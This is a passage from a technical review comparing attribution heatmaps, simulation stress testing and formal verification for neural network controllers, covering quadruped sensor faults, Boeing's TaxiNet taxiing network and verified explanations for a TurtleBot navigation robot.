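The ranking can still help testers decide where to start. The hip joints that swing the rear legs scored highly for trotting, and the front knees scored higher than the rear ones for bounding, so the encoders on those joints are good ones to test first. Among simulation errors, linear velocity is worth testing early because a simulator provides it exactly, while a real robot has to estimate it.

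Yu and colleagues also suggest multiplying each importance score by the sensor's typical error as a fraction of its range. At the noise levels used in their robustness tests, that fraction is 1.1% for a knee angle (0.02 of 1.78 radians) and 0.5% for a component of the gravity vector (0.01 of 2). If the two had equal importance scores, the knee encoder would rank higher.

Their robustness tests added random noise to the key inputs, changed the robot's mass by 10% and threw a 10-kilogram box at it, but did not disable a sensor. A test that did so could work as follows:

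1. Keep the trained controller fixed and introduce each fault at the physical device. A faulty knee encoder would then also corrupt the joint velocity, the foot position and the estimate of linear velocity.
2. Try readings stuck at zero, frozen at the last value, shifted by a constant and drifting slowly. Increase the shift until the robot falls, and compare that value with the sensor's specification.
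3. Start the faults at different points in the movement, such as when the robot is rolling over and when it is standing up.
4. Compare each run with a fault-free run from the same starting state, and record falls and errors in speed and heading.
5. Include low-ranked sensors and pairs of sensors, to find out where the ranking is misleading.

If no run with a given fault ends in a fall, the 3/*n* bound from the braking robot's random tests applies for the simulated conditions. The networks have only two hidden layers of 256 units, so a formal verifier might prove, for a small range of states, that an encoder error of up to 0.02 radians never changes a target angle by more than a set amount. Proving that the robot stays upright would be much harder, because its motion changes abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground.

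### Missing readings and wrong readings

Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, using a fixed controller for three simulated four-legged robots. On one of them, the Go2, a constant error of 0.3 radians per second in the measured turning rate prevented walking in all 16 runs. Yu and colleagues' controllers had coped with random noise in angular velocity that had a standard deviation of 0.4. The robots and controllers differ, but a likely reason for the different results is that random errors largely average out over a few steps, while a constant error keeps pushing the robot the same way.

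Removing the same reading altogether can be harmless. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion*, trained an A1 controller with random parts of its input hidden. The controller then performed well without any one of angular velocity, joint velocities, foot contact or its previous actions. But testing sensors one at a time would have missed a failure. When the team removed angular velocity, joint velocities and foot contact together and shortened the controller's memory, it performed poorly until they trained it further.

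A sensor's importance also depends on the terrain. The legged robot in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) could still cross most terrain with its upper front camera disabled, but it struggled to climb high obstacles.

Attribution was more useful in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment once a fault had occurred. To score each sensor, they squared how far its readings were from healthy values at the same point in the gait, and multiplied this by the square of how strongly the controller's output responds to that sensor. On the Go2, this score identified the faulty sensor for 33 of 37 faults, while the deviation alone identified 8. When they used the score to choose which sensor's readings to correct, the robot walked in 408 of 640 runs, compared with 259 without correction and 451 when they specified the faulty sensor themselves.

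## An aircraft taxiing network examined by heatmaps, simulation and proof

Researchers have applied attribution, simulation testing and formal verification to the same task, keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centre line of a runway. Boeing built an experimental network for it, called TaxiNet. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, and the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. A hand-written steering law turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use the law

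$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated distance, $\hat\theta$ the estimated heading error and φ the steering angle. The minus signs make the aircraft steer back towards the line.

The simulator provides the aircraft's true position, so testers can measure the network's error on every image. They can't do the same for the torque at a robot arm's elbow, because nobody knows the one correct value.

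The studies use two networks. Boeing's has 24 layers, five of them convolutional, and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) designed a much smaller one, small enough for a verifier to analyse. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the image to greyscale, divided it into 128 squares and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each square, which preserves the painted lines. The 128 averages are the inputs to the small network, which has only 32 ReLUs.

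### Heatmaps for an estimate and for its accuracy

Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *Case Study*, applied Grad-CAM++, a refinement of GradCAM, to Boeing's network. If $A^k$ are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, the heatmap for an output *y* is

$$H = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k\Big), \qquad w_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^k_{ij}\, \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

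The method ignores negative gradients, so it highlights only what would raise *y*. The weights α keep a feature from fading out of the heatmap just because it covers a small area.

For an image classifier, *y* is the score of a category such as "dog", and the pixels that raise the score reasonably explain why the network chose that category. When *y* is the aircraft's estimated distance from the centre line, however, pixels that raise the estimate only move it towards one side of the runway. If the aircraft is on the centre line and the network correctly outputs zero, an explanation should also include the pixels that keep the estimate from being higher. When Kadron and colleagues applied the method to the distance output, it highlighted most of the image.

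They then asked a question with a yes-or-no answer: is the estimate within 1 metre of the true distance? To answer it from inside the network, they used a tool called Prophecy, which looks for neuron activation patterns. A neuron counts as on if its output is positive and off otherwise. Prophecy recorded the states of the neurons in the fully connected layers for 13,885 images and trained a decision tree to separate accurate estimates from inaccurate ones. Such a tree splits the images by whether one neuron is on, splits each group again by another neuron, and continues until the groups are no longer mixed. Each path through the tree gives a rule, for example:

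$$\text{neurons 33, 53, 64, 67 and 71 all off} \;\Rightarrow\; |\hat p - p| \le 1 \text{ metre}$$

This rule covered 1,792 of the images. Kadron and colleagues ran Grad-CAM++ again, using the neurons in the rule instead of the distance output. The heatmap now highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centre line, where experts thought the network should get its information.

The second heatmap is easier to read, but it shows what affects five neurons whose states accompany accurate estimates, not everything the estimate depends on. All five neurons are off, and the heatmap does not distinguish pixels that keep them off from pixels that push them towards switching on, which an engineer would want to know. The engineer also has many rules to choose from when deciding what to display, since Prophecy found 396 for accurate estimates and 418 for inaccurate ones across three definitions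 of accuracy.

Kadron and colleagues also averaged heatmaps over consecutive frames that fitted the same rule, to remove details peculiar to one image. Averaging works only while the scene stays similar. An average over 236 images highlighted just a small spot, because the relevant feature appeared in different places in different images.

They used the same technique to look for causes of errors larger than 1 metre. In one sequence, the heatmap highlighted a blue line, which they think probably interfered with the distance estimate. In another, it highlighted nothing, which they take to mean that the network had no distinct feature to work from.

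The blue line is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not remove it from the images and run the network again. Like the text tags on the X-rays, a conspicuous line could be highlighted without causing the error.

### Proofs about the distance estimate

Kadron and colleagues also tried to prove that their rules hold for images outside the dataset. Their solver, Marabou, could not handle the convolutions in Boeing's network or its activation function, a smooth relative of the ReLU. They trained a simpler network on the same data, but it was not accurate enough. They therefore tested the rules for Boeing's network on another 2,777 images. The best rules for accurate estimates were very precise, and the best rules for inaccurate estimates were right more than 70% of the time.

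For proofs, they turned to the small network. They took a sequence of consecutive images that fitted one rule, and found the lowest and highest value of each of the 128 pixels. These ranges define a box that contains every image in the sequence and infinitely many others. Marabou then tried to prove that

$$\forall x \in [x_{\min}, x_{\max}]:\quad \text{rule}(x) \Rightarrow |\hat p(x)| \le 10 \text{ metres}$$

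The team obtained proofs for 33 of 111 sequences of at least five images, the longest containing 17 images. They obtained none for random sequences, whose images did not have to fit a common rule. The rules therefore seem to pick out images that the network processes in a similar way.

In a separate search over 58 sequences of at least two images, Marabou found counterexamples in 19. Some of these may be images that no camera could take. If a bright line moves from one column of pixels to the next during a sequence, the box also contains an image in which both columns are bright and another in which both are dark. Kadron and colleagues converted the counterexamples back into full-size runway images, and 17 of the 19 still fitted the rule. This makes them useful for debugging but does not show that they are realistic.

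The 10-metre bound limits the network's estimate, not the aircraft's position, and is easy to misread because 10 metres is also the distance from the centre line to the edge of the runway. A network that always output zero would satisfy the bound for every image, and the aircraft would never steer. Smaller errors also matter. An aircraft taxiing steadily along the runway has a heading error and a steering angle of zero, so if the heading estimate is right, the steering law requires $\hat p = 0$. If the network always places the aircraft 2 metres too far to the right, the aircraft will settle 2 metres to the left of the line, where the distance estimate will stay at zero.

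A proof that the estimate is accurate would be more useful, but it would require a formula for the true distance in every image in the box, and nobody has one.

The bound held trivially for Boeing's network because its designers had clipped the outputs to 10 metres and 90 degrees, which kept the distance within the limits for any picture.

### A search for disturbances that cause a failure

To find out where the aircraft goes, testers have to run the network in a closed loop, with its outputs steering the aircraft. Julian and colleagues first ran 400 ordinary simulations of the small network in the X-Plane flight simulator, under four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was at most about a metre from the centre line. They then used adaptive stress testing to search for small changes to the images that would drive the aircraft off the taxiway.

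A tester can change 128 pixels every second in far too many ways to try them all. Julian and colleagues reduced this to one choice per second, consisting of a limit δ on how much any pixel may change, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and a sign for the direction of steering. For the current image, Marabou finds a disturbance within the limit that changes the steering command as much as possible in that direction. A tree search makes the choice at each second, looking for the most likely failure and assuming that disturbances follow a normal distribution in which small ones are more common. The table gives some results for searches that used the full limit at every step.

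| Limit on the change to each pixel | Time until the aircraft left the taxiway | Log-likelihood of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | No failure found | – |
| 0.028 | 26 s | −125.8 |
| 0.035 | 21 s | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | 11 s | −98.1 |

The strongest disturbance gives the most likely failure because it needs only 11 steps. At a limit of 0.035, constantly pushing the steering one way did not make the aircraft leave the taxiway, but the search found that disturbances that turned it right and then sharply left would. When Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou with 5,000 random disturbances per image, the search took about as long, and the aircraft never got more than 5 metres from the line.

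The failures also suggested a cause. The disturbances darkened the lines at the edge of the taxiway, and the aircraft crossed the centre line in a gap between two dashes, where the network's output was especially easy to change. Julian and colleagues tested whether the gap mattered by replaying the disturbance strategy from other starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway when it did not. They found this weakness without a heatmap, and the follow-up test makes this explanation more convincing than the one for the blue line.

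The tree search took between one and six hours on a desktop computer, and it may have missed a failure at a limit of 0.027. The likelihoods are also rough because they depend only on the largest change to any pixel. A slight dimming of the whole image therefore counts as no more likely than a pattern tailored to mislead this network.

### Faults found by varying the time of day and the weather

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, looked for failures in conditions that an airport could actually produce. They tested Boeing's network in X-Plane while varying the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line, which is much stricter than the 10-metre bound. Because some runs started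 up to 8 metres away, the team gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get there:

$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,\big(|p| \le 1.5\big)$$

The diamond means "at some time in the next 10 seconds", and *p* is now the true distance.

In more than 4,000 random runs of 30 seconds each, the aircraft met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of the runs it left the runway. With so many runs, the margin of error on the first figure is about 1.5 percentage points. However, the figure applies only to the mix of conditions the team chose, in which every time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. was equally likely. The runs required only about 33 hours of simulated taxiing.

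Plotting the results against each condition revealed several faults. The network performed badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also steered the aircraft completely off the runway near an intersection, where another runway interrupted the painted lines. On clear afternoons, its performance was poor and varied erratically with the time, which was harder to explain because the lines were bright and easy to see.

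When the team compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. They repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic variation disappeared. There was no such intervention test for the blue line. The team had also varied a tyre mark on the runway but dropped it from the tests because its effect was negligible.

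To check whether the steering law was at fault, Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the true distance and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates had caused all the failures.

The team next retrained the network on the same number of images, drawn from a wider range of conditions.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
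|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on varied conditions removed the dependence on the time of day and the clouds, but it did not solve the problem at the intersection. Even the last network typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. As an alternative, the team took the network retrained on random conditions and trained it further with extra intersection images, but its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues note that a failure rate of 14% is far too high for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never intended to deploy this prototype.

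### A generative model in place of the camera

Proving where the aircraft can go requires a mathematical description of the images the camera could take from each position. Katz and colleagues obtained one by training a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes the aircraft's distance and heading error, plus two numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. It outputs an 8-by-16-pixel image. They attached the generator to the small network that Julian and colleagues had designed, forming a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

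The proof then works as follows:

1. Divide all combinations of distance and heading error into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Each of the 16,384 cells is about 17 centimetres wide and covers about half a degree.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angle that any image from that cell could produce.
3. Calculate where the aircraft could be one step later, and mark every cell that overlaps with this region.
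4. Work backwards from the cells outside the runway to find every cell from which the aircraft might leave it. The remaining cells are safe.

Step 2 requires solving two optimization problems per cell, or 32,768 in total. The method guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. It could not establish safety for an aircraft that starts near the edge and points outwards, which probably has no time to turn. Katz and colleagues also followed the cells forwards in time and showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

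Julian and colleagues had made the same network steer an aircraft off the taxiway by changing each pixel by at most 0.028. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only images that the generator can produce, because the generator was trained on images without such disturbances. Its training images also covered only a 200-metre stretch of runway, so the proof would not apply to an intersection further along, or to times of day or weather missing from those images.

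Katz and colleagues measured how well the generator covers real images by calculating the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. For the generator they used, the worst match differed by a slight shift in the angle of the edge line. But this check uses the training images, so it cannot reveal conditions missing from them. Katz and colleagues also restricted the two extra inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8, because more extreme values often produced odd-looking images. By their measure, this reduced coverage only slightly.

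### Proofs for larger networks

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) found that rounding to whole cells at every step can make a proof fail. Its example is a car that brakes for an obstacle, using a larger network with convolutional layers. Suppose the car is 60 metres from the obstacle and moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second. It travels at most 1.5 centimetres in one control step of 0.05 seconds. That can take it into the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide, and the method then assumes that the car could be anywhere in that cell. After about 100 steps, or five seconds, the method calculates that the car could have reached the obstacle.

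They solve this by combining two or three control steps into one large network and rounding only at the end. For the taxiing aircraft, this reduced the final region around the centre line from 661 cells to 240. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) also builds on the taxiing proof and extends the analysis to continuous time.

The braking car was still difficult to verify. Of 10,000 starting cells, Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 safe and found failures in 3,463 by simulation, leaving 3,868 undecided. Running the controller 5 times a second instead of 20 reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car then moved further between roundings. The slower controller was also a little less safe, because the car failed from slightly more starting cells.

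Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, partly by working backwards from collisions. This took 1,043 hours on graphics processors, nearly all of it on the previously undecided cells.

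Akinwande and colleagues also designed a better generator to replace the camera. Its extra inputs are physical quantities, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions, such as lighting, rather than a range of numbers with no clear meaning. On runway images not used in its training, it scored up to 0.904 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.849 for the generator that Katz and colleagues used in their proof. With colour images of the braking scene, Akinwande and colleagues decided more than 80% of the cells in 550 hours.

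For that result, Akinwande and colleagues had to replace the attention layers in the network that estimates the car's distance with convolutional layers, which are easier to verify. In a test limited to 10 hours of computation, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network but only 10 with the attention network. However, the attention network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate, so an engineer may have to choose between a network that works better and one that permits more proofs. They also acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the real camera.

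Attribution can help build such a generator. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a training procedure that covers one patch of an image at a time and measures how much the controller's action changes. The procedure then gives more weight to the pixels that matter most to the controller, so that the generator reproduces them more accurately. The resulting model gave much tighter bounds on how safely a car braked than a generative adversarial network did. However, it produces only one image for each position, so a proof covers no variation in light or weather. Relying on the heatmap is also risky, because covering one patch at a time can miss duplicate cues, such as two lane lines, and the generator may then reproduce both poorly. Geng and colleagues guard against this by also penalizing any difference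 between the actions the real and generated images produce.

### Probabilities in place of the camera and network

None of these proofs covers Boeing's own network. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analysed that network by replacing both it and the camera with a table of probabilities. The team estimated these by running the network on 11,108 images and counting how often it gave each answer for each true position. To keep the table small, they divided distance into five ranges and heading into three.

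| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network is much better at recognizing a turn to the left than one to the right, perhaps because the camera is on one wing. The analysis calculates how such errors affect the aircraft. If the aircraft is on the centre line but pointing right, and it steers further right, the simplified model counts it as turned beyond the safe limit of 35 degrees. This happens mainly when the network estimates the distance correctly (a probability of 84.2%) but estimates that the aircraft points left (10.7%). The probability of both is 0.842 × 0.107, or 9.0%, and less common combinations of errors raise the total to 9.5%.

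A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up such probabilities over every possible sequence of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop. The result is the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far, so it doesn't prove that neither can happen. It is also only as reliable as the percentages in the table. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but could do so for only four steps within two hours.

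The system can also use neuron activation patterns to reject images. If an image matches a pattern associated with large errors, the system discards it and takes another. After several matches in a row, it stops the aircraft or switches to a safe mode. About 82% of the images passed this check, and 76% of the headings for those images were correct, up from 70% without the check. In the example above, the probability of the wrong turn falls from 9.5% to just under 5%.

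The analysis assumes that each image is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Real errors probably come in runs, because a shadow or a blue line stays in view for many frames. In the study by Kadron and colleagues, one pattern for large distance errors matched up to 34 consecutive images, and one for heading errors matched up to 65. Taking another picture a moment later may therefore help less than the model predicts.

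Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found a related problem with pooling images. Boeing's network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If half of all taxiing happens in each kind of light, a pooled table gives an error rate of 27.4%, and the probability of five errors in a row appears to be about 0.16%. But the light stays the same from one image to the next, so the probability is 2.1% on dark runs and about 1.0% overall, more than six times the pooled figure. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate table for each condition and combine the results. They can also bound the probability of failure when the order of conditions is unknown, if an expert has listed the conditions that matter.

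Another option is to analyze the system without the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives the conditions that the network's estimates would have to meet for the rest of the taxiing system to be safe. Watson and colleagues point out that such conditions guarantee safety if the network meets them, but do not measure the risk if it does not.

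### The three approaches compared

No study has applied all three approaches to the same network. The heatmaps and simulated weather tests were used on Boeing's network and the proofs on the small one, so the results may differ partly because the networks do.

Even so, simulation was the most productive approach for finding faults and their causes. It revealed failures under realistic conditions, and Fremont and colleagues used the same simulator to repeat the runs without the shadow. They had found the shadow by looking through images, which was practical because they varied only a few conditions. With dozens of conditions, a heatmap of the failed runs could help narrow down the cause. It would help less with the intersection, where missing painted lines caused the problem, because a heatmap can highlight only what is in the image.

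Proof is most useful after engineers have fixed the faults they know about, because it can rule out failures that no one thought to simulate. It can do this only if the generator's training images include the conditions in which the network failed before, such as afternoon shadows and runway intersections.

| Approach | Found | Missed | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps from neuron patterns (Kadron and colleagues) | Use of the gap between nose and centre line; a blue line as a possible cause of errors | Whether removing the blue line corrects the estimate; where the aircraft goes | Patterns from 13,885 images hold for other images |
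| Proofs about single estimates (Kadron and colleagues) | A 10-metre bound on the estimate for 33 of 111 sequences; counterexamples in 19 of 58 | The aircraft's position; any proof for Boeing's network | The ranges of pixel values describe realistic images |
| Search for disturbances (Julian and colleagues) | Failures when pixels change by 0.028; weakness between the dashes of the centre line | Whether smaller disturbances are safe | Likelihood depends only on the largest change to a pixel |
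| Simulated conditions (Fremont and colleagues) | Failures caused by shadows, dim light and an intersection | Conditions outside the test; rare failures | The simulator resembles a real airport |
| Proof with a generated camera image (Katz and colleagues) | The aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions | Small pixel disturbances; intersections; other weather and times of day | The generator covers every image the camera could take |
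| Probabilistic analysis (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | The probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far; a benefit from discarding suspect images | Errors that persist over many frames; causes of errors | Images are independent and representative |

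## A navigation robot: explanations that are themselves proved

Some researchers combine attribution with formal verification. They look for a small set of inputs that determines the controller's action, rather than scoring every input. If those inputs keep their current values, the controller provably chooses the same action however the other inputs vary within a stated range. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to controllers for the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

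### Freeing one input at a time

Let *a*(*x*) be the action for input *x*, and let *D* be the set of inputs that the proof has to cover. A set *E* of inputs is a sufficient explanation if

$$\forall x' \in D:\quad \big(x'_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \in E\big) \;\Rightarrow\; a(x') = a(x)$$

The set of all inputs always meets this condition, so the aim is to find a smaller one. An explanation is minimal if removing any input from it breaks the guarantee. A simple algorithm finds one:

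1. Fix every input at its current value.
2. Free one input and ask a verifier whether any values of the free inputs could change the action.
3. If the verifier proves that none can, leave the input free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the input again.
4. Do the same for each remaining input.

One pass is enough, because an input that cannot be freed now cannot be freed later, when even more inputs are free.

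Suppose a robot has three distance sensors, with readings from 0 (contact) to 1 (nothing in range). It drives forward if

$$2\,d_{\text{front}} + d_{\text{left}} + d_{\text{right}} > 1.5$$

and turns otherwise. The readings are now 0.9 in front, 0.9 on the left and 0.8 on the right. The total is 3.5, so the robot drives forward. The table follows the algorithm when it starts with the front sensor.

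| Sensor tested | Free sensors | Lowest possible total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | Front | 1.7 | Proof: the sensor stays free |
| Left | Front, left | 0.8 | Counterexample: fix it again |
| Right | Front, right | 0.9 | Counterexample: fix it again |

The explanation consists of the left and right sensors. If the algorithm starts with those two instead, it can free both, since the total stays at 1.8 or more. The explanation is then the front sensor alone. Both explanations are minimal, but only the second is a minimum explanation, meaning the smallest possible.

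To find a minimum explanation, engineers can first look for contrastive sets, which are sets of inputs that could change the action if their values changed. Here the two smallest sets are the front and left sensors, and the front and right sensors. Every explanation must contain at least one input from each contrastive set, and the front sensor belongs to both of these.

### Independence is not safety

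The explanation based on the two side readings proves that, with those readings, the robot would drive forward even with an obstacle touching its front sensor, so the controller is dangerous. An engineer who computed only the minimum explanation, the front sensor alone, would miss this fault. That explanation is also proved correct, and it looks reassuring because the robot drives forward when the way ahead is clear. Attribution scores would not reveal the fault either. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give 1.8 to the front sensor, 0.9 to the left and 0.8 to the right.

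If the verifier can free an input, that input makes no difference to this action within the stated range. Under the impossibility theorem, a score of zero cannot show this. Engineers would want the verifier to be able to free a banner beside a test track, but not a front distance sensor. They can therefore list the inputs that ought to matter for an action and check whether the verifier can free each one, which takes only one query per input.

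The guarantee also applies only at the exact values of the fixed inputs. If the front reading falls from 0.9 to 0.75, that reading alone no longer guarantees that the robot drives forward. A safety requirement can cover many more situations, such as requiring that the robot never drive forward when the front reading is below 0.2. For this controller, a verifier could return a counterexample with readings of 0 in front, 0.9 on the left and 0.8 on the right.

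### Several steps of a TurtleBot's run

The TurtleBot's controller has nine inputs: seven lidar (laser distance) readings taken 30 degrees apart, and the angle and distance to a target. It chooses between driving forward, turning left and turning right. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

Bassan and colleagues wanted to explain whole sequences of actions, so an explanation contains a set of inputs for each step, and fixing all of them must guarantee every action in the sequence. A run of eight steps has 72 inputs, but the robot's motion links most of them. When the robot turns by 30 degrees, each lidar reading moves one place along, the angle to the target changes by a known amount, and the distance to the target stays the same. Eight of the nine inputs at the next step therefore follow from the current ones. Fixing a reading once also fixes it in later steps while it stays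 in view, and the verifier can exclude impossible sequences of readings.

The most direct method gives the verifier one copy of the network for every step, which makes the queries very slow. The team's incremental method starts with all inputs fixed and frees them one step at a time. Because the later inputs are still fixed, the first action that could change is the one at the current step, so each query needs only one copy of the network. Another method finds contrastive sets for single steps, then works backwards to check whether the robot could reach the values that change the action.

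The team trained 100 controllers and recorded one run of six to eight steps for each. They counted the first step of each run, the first two steps, and so on as separate cases, for a total of 647.

| Method | Average number of inputs kept | Average time | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain each step separately | 24 | 1 s | 100% |
| All steps in one query | 6 | 1,084 s | 91.2% |
| Incremental | 6 | 764 s | 97.1% |
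| Minimum explanation from contrastive sets | 5 | 267 s | 96.8% |

The averages exclude cases that timed out. Explaining each step separately is fast, but it ignores the robot's motion and keeps about four times as many inputs as the incremental method.

These proofs use a simplified model of the robot. Every step except possibly the last was a turn, so the team did not have to model how the readings change as the robot drives forward. The rule for turns assumes exact readings and stationary objects, so it fails if a person walks past. The team also restricted lidar readings during turns to 0.2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, which excludes the closest obstacles.

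The team compared its explanations with two popular attribution methods. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs near the current input. Each method could pick as many inputs as the proved explanation contained. For single steps, LIME's chosen inputs were sufficient in 20% of cases and SHAP's in 23%. For two steps, the figures were 0% and 2%, and for six or more steps neither method succeeded. The team did not test gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. It describes LIME and SHAP as highly scalable but does not report how long they took.

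This test is hard for methods that were not designed to find sufficient sets. If the smallest explanation contains three of the nine inputs, there are 84 sets of that size, and perhaps only one is sufficient. The results show that engineers can't treat the top-ranked inputs as a complete explanation of an action, though the scores may still be accurate measures of contribution.

### VeriX and the taxiing images

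A camera image has far more inputs, and for most of them it makes little sense to consider every possible value. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, let each free pixel change by at most ε and require the output to change by at most δ:

$$\big(x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in E,\;\; |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i \notin E\big) \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta$$

For a classifier, the predicted category must stay the same.

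VeriX uses a simple form of attribution to decide which pixels to free first. It changes each pixel on its own, measures the effect on the output, and starts with the pixels that have the least effect. Misleading attribution scores cannot invalidate the guarantee, because the verifier checks every step, but they can make the explanation larger. On images of handwritten digits, VeriX kept an average of 181 of the 784 pixels, compared with 294 when it tested pixels in random order. For each pixel it keeps, it also produces an altered image that changes the prediction.

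Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with LIME and Anchors. Anchors uses random samples to look for parts of an image that are almost sufficient for the prediction.

| Method | Digits: pixels kept | Digits: time | Traffic signs: pixels kept | Traffic signs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 | 175 s | 357 | 854 s |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 s | 558 | 26 s |
| LIME | 433 | 9 s | 453 | 8 s |

When the pixels in each Anchors explanation were combined with 1,000 other images from the same dataset, only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs gave the same prediction every time. The VeriX guarantee covers much smaller changes, up to 5% of the brightness range for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs, so the comparison doesn't show how VeriX explanations would do on the same test.

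Wu and colleagues also trained their own network to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centre line, using greyscale images of 27 by 54 pixels. The explanations included the centre line and the more distant line, as an engineer would hope. They also included dark areas at the bottom of the image. According to Wu and colleagues, the network uses these areas to determine whether the centre line is there. Many heatmaps would not show that the absence of a line matters.

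The free pixels could change by 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimate would therefore remain acceptable under modest changes, such as weather-related changes in brightness. But the proof does not cover such a change, because clouds darken the whole image, including the pixels that the proof holds fixed. Like the earlier proofs about taxiing networks, this one does not establish whether the original estimate was right.

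### Choosing the range

The explanation can change completely depending on how much each input is allowed to vary. For one image of a handwritten 0, the explanation was empty when each pixel could change by only 1%, because VeriX could free every pixel. For the robot with three distance sensors, the explanation is also empty if each reading can change by 0.4. If each can change by 0.6, an algorithm that tests the front sensor first and then the left keeps only the right sensor in the explanation. Over the full range, it keeps both side sensors.

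An empty explanation can still be valuable, because if the range matches the sensors' maximum error, it proves that no combination of such errors changes the action. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) similarly computes guaranteed bounds on a navigation controller's outputs when its observations contain limited errors. The method relies on small networks because verification takes more computation as networks grow.

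In many situations, only some changes of action are dangerous. A TurtleBot turning left to avoid a wall could safely turn right instead, but not drive forward. The TurtleBot explanations treat both changes alike. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) let the user name the dangerous alternative, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. Their method ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that confusion. It then searches for the longest list of top-ranked pixels that can all change by ε without the network preferring the dangerous answer. The proof compares only the network's original answer with the dangerous one, so the network could still switch to a third.

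### Larger networks

Computing one VeriX explanation for a taxiing image took 115 seconds with a small fully connected network and almost two and a half hours with a convolutional one. The method needs a query for every pixel, and each query takes longer on a more complex network. Verifiers that compute only approximate bounds can reduce this time. The resulting explanations are still sufficient but may include unnecessary pixels, because the verifier cannot always confirm that a pixel can be left out. On the digits, the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels.

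Researchers have since found two ways to reduce the work. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose output range is guaranteed to contain the original output. Any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a proof fails because the smaller network is too coarse, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The method reduced the average time per traffic sign from 6.5 to 2.8 hours.

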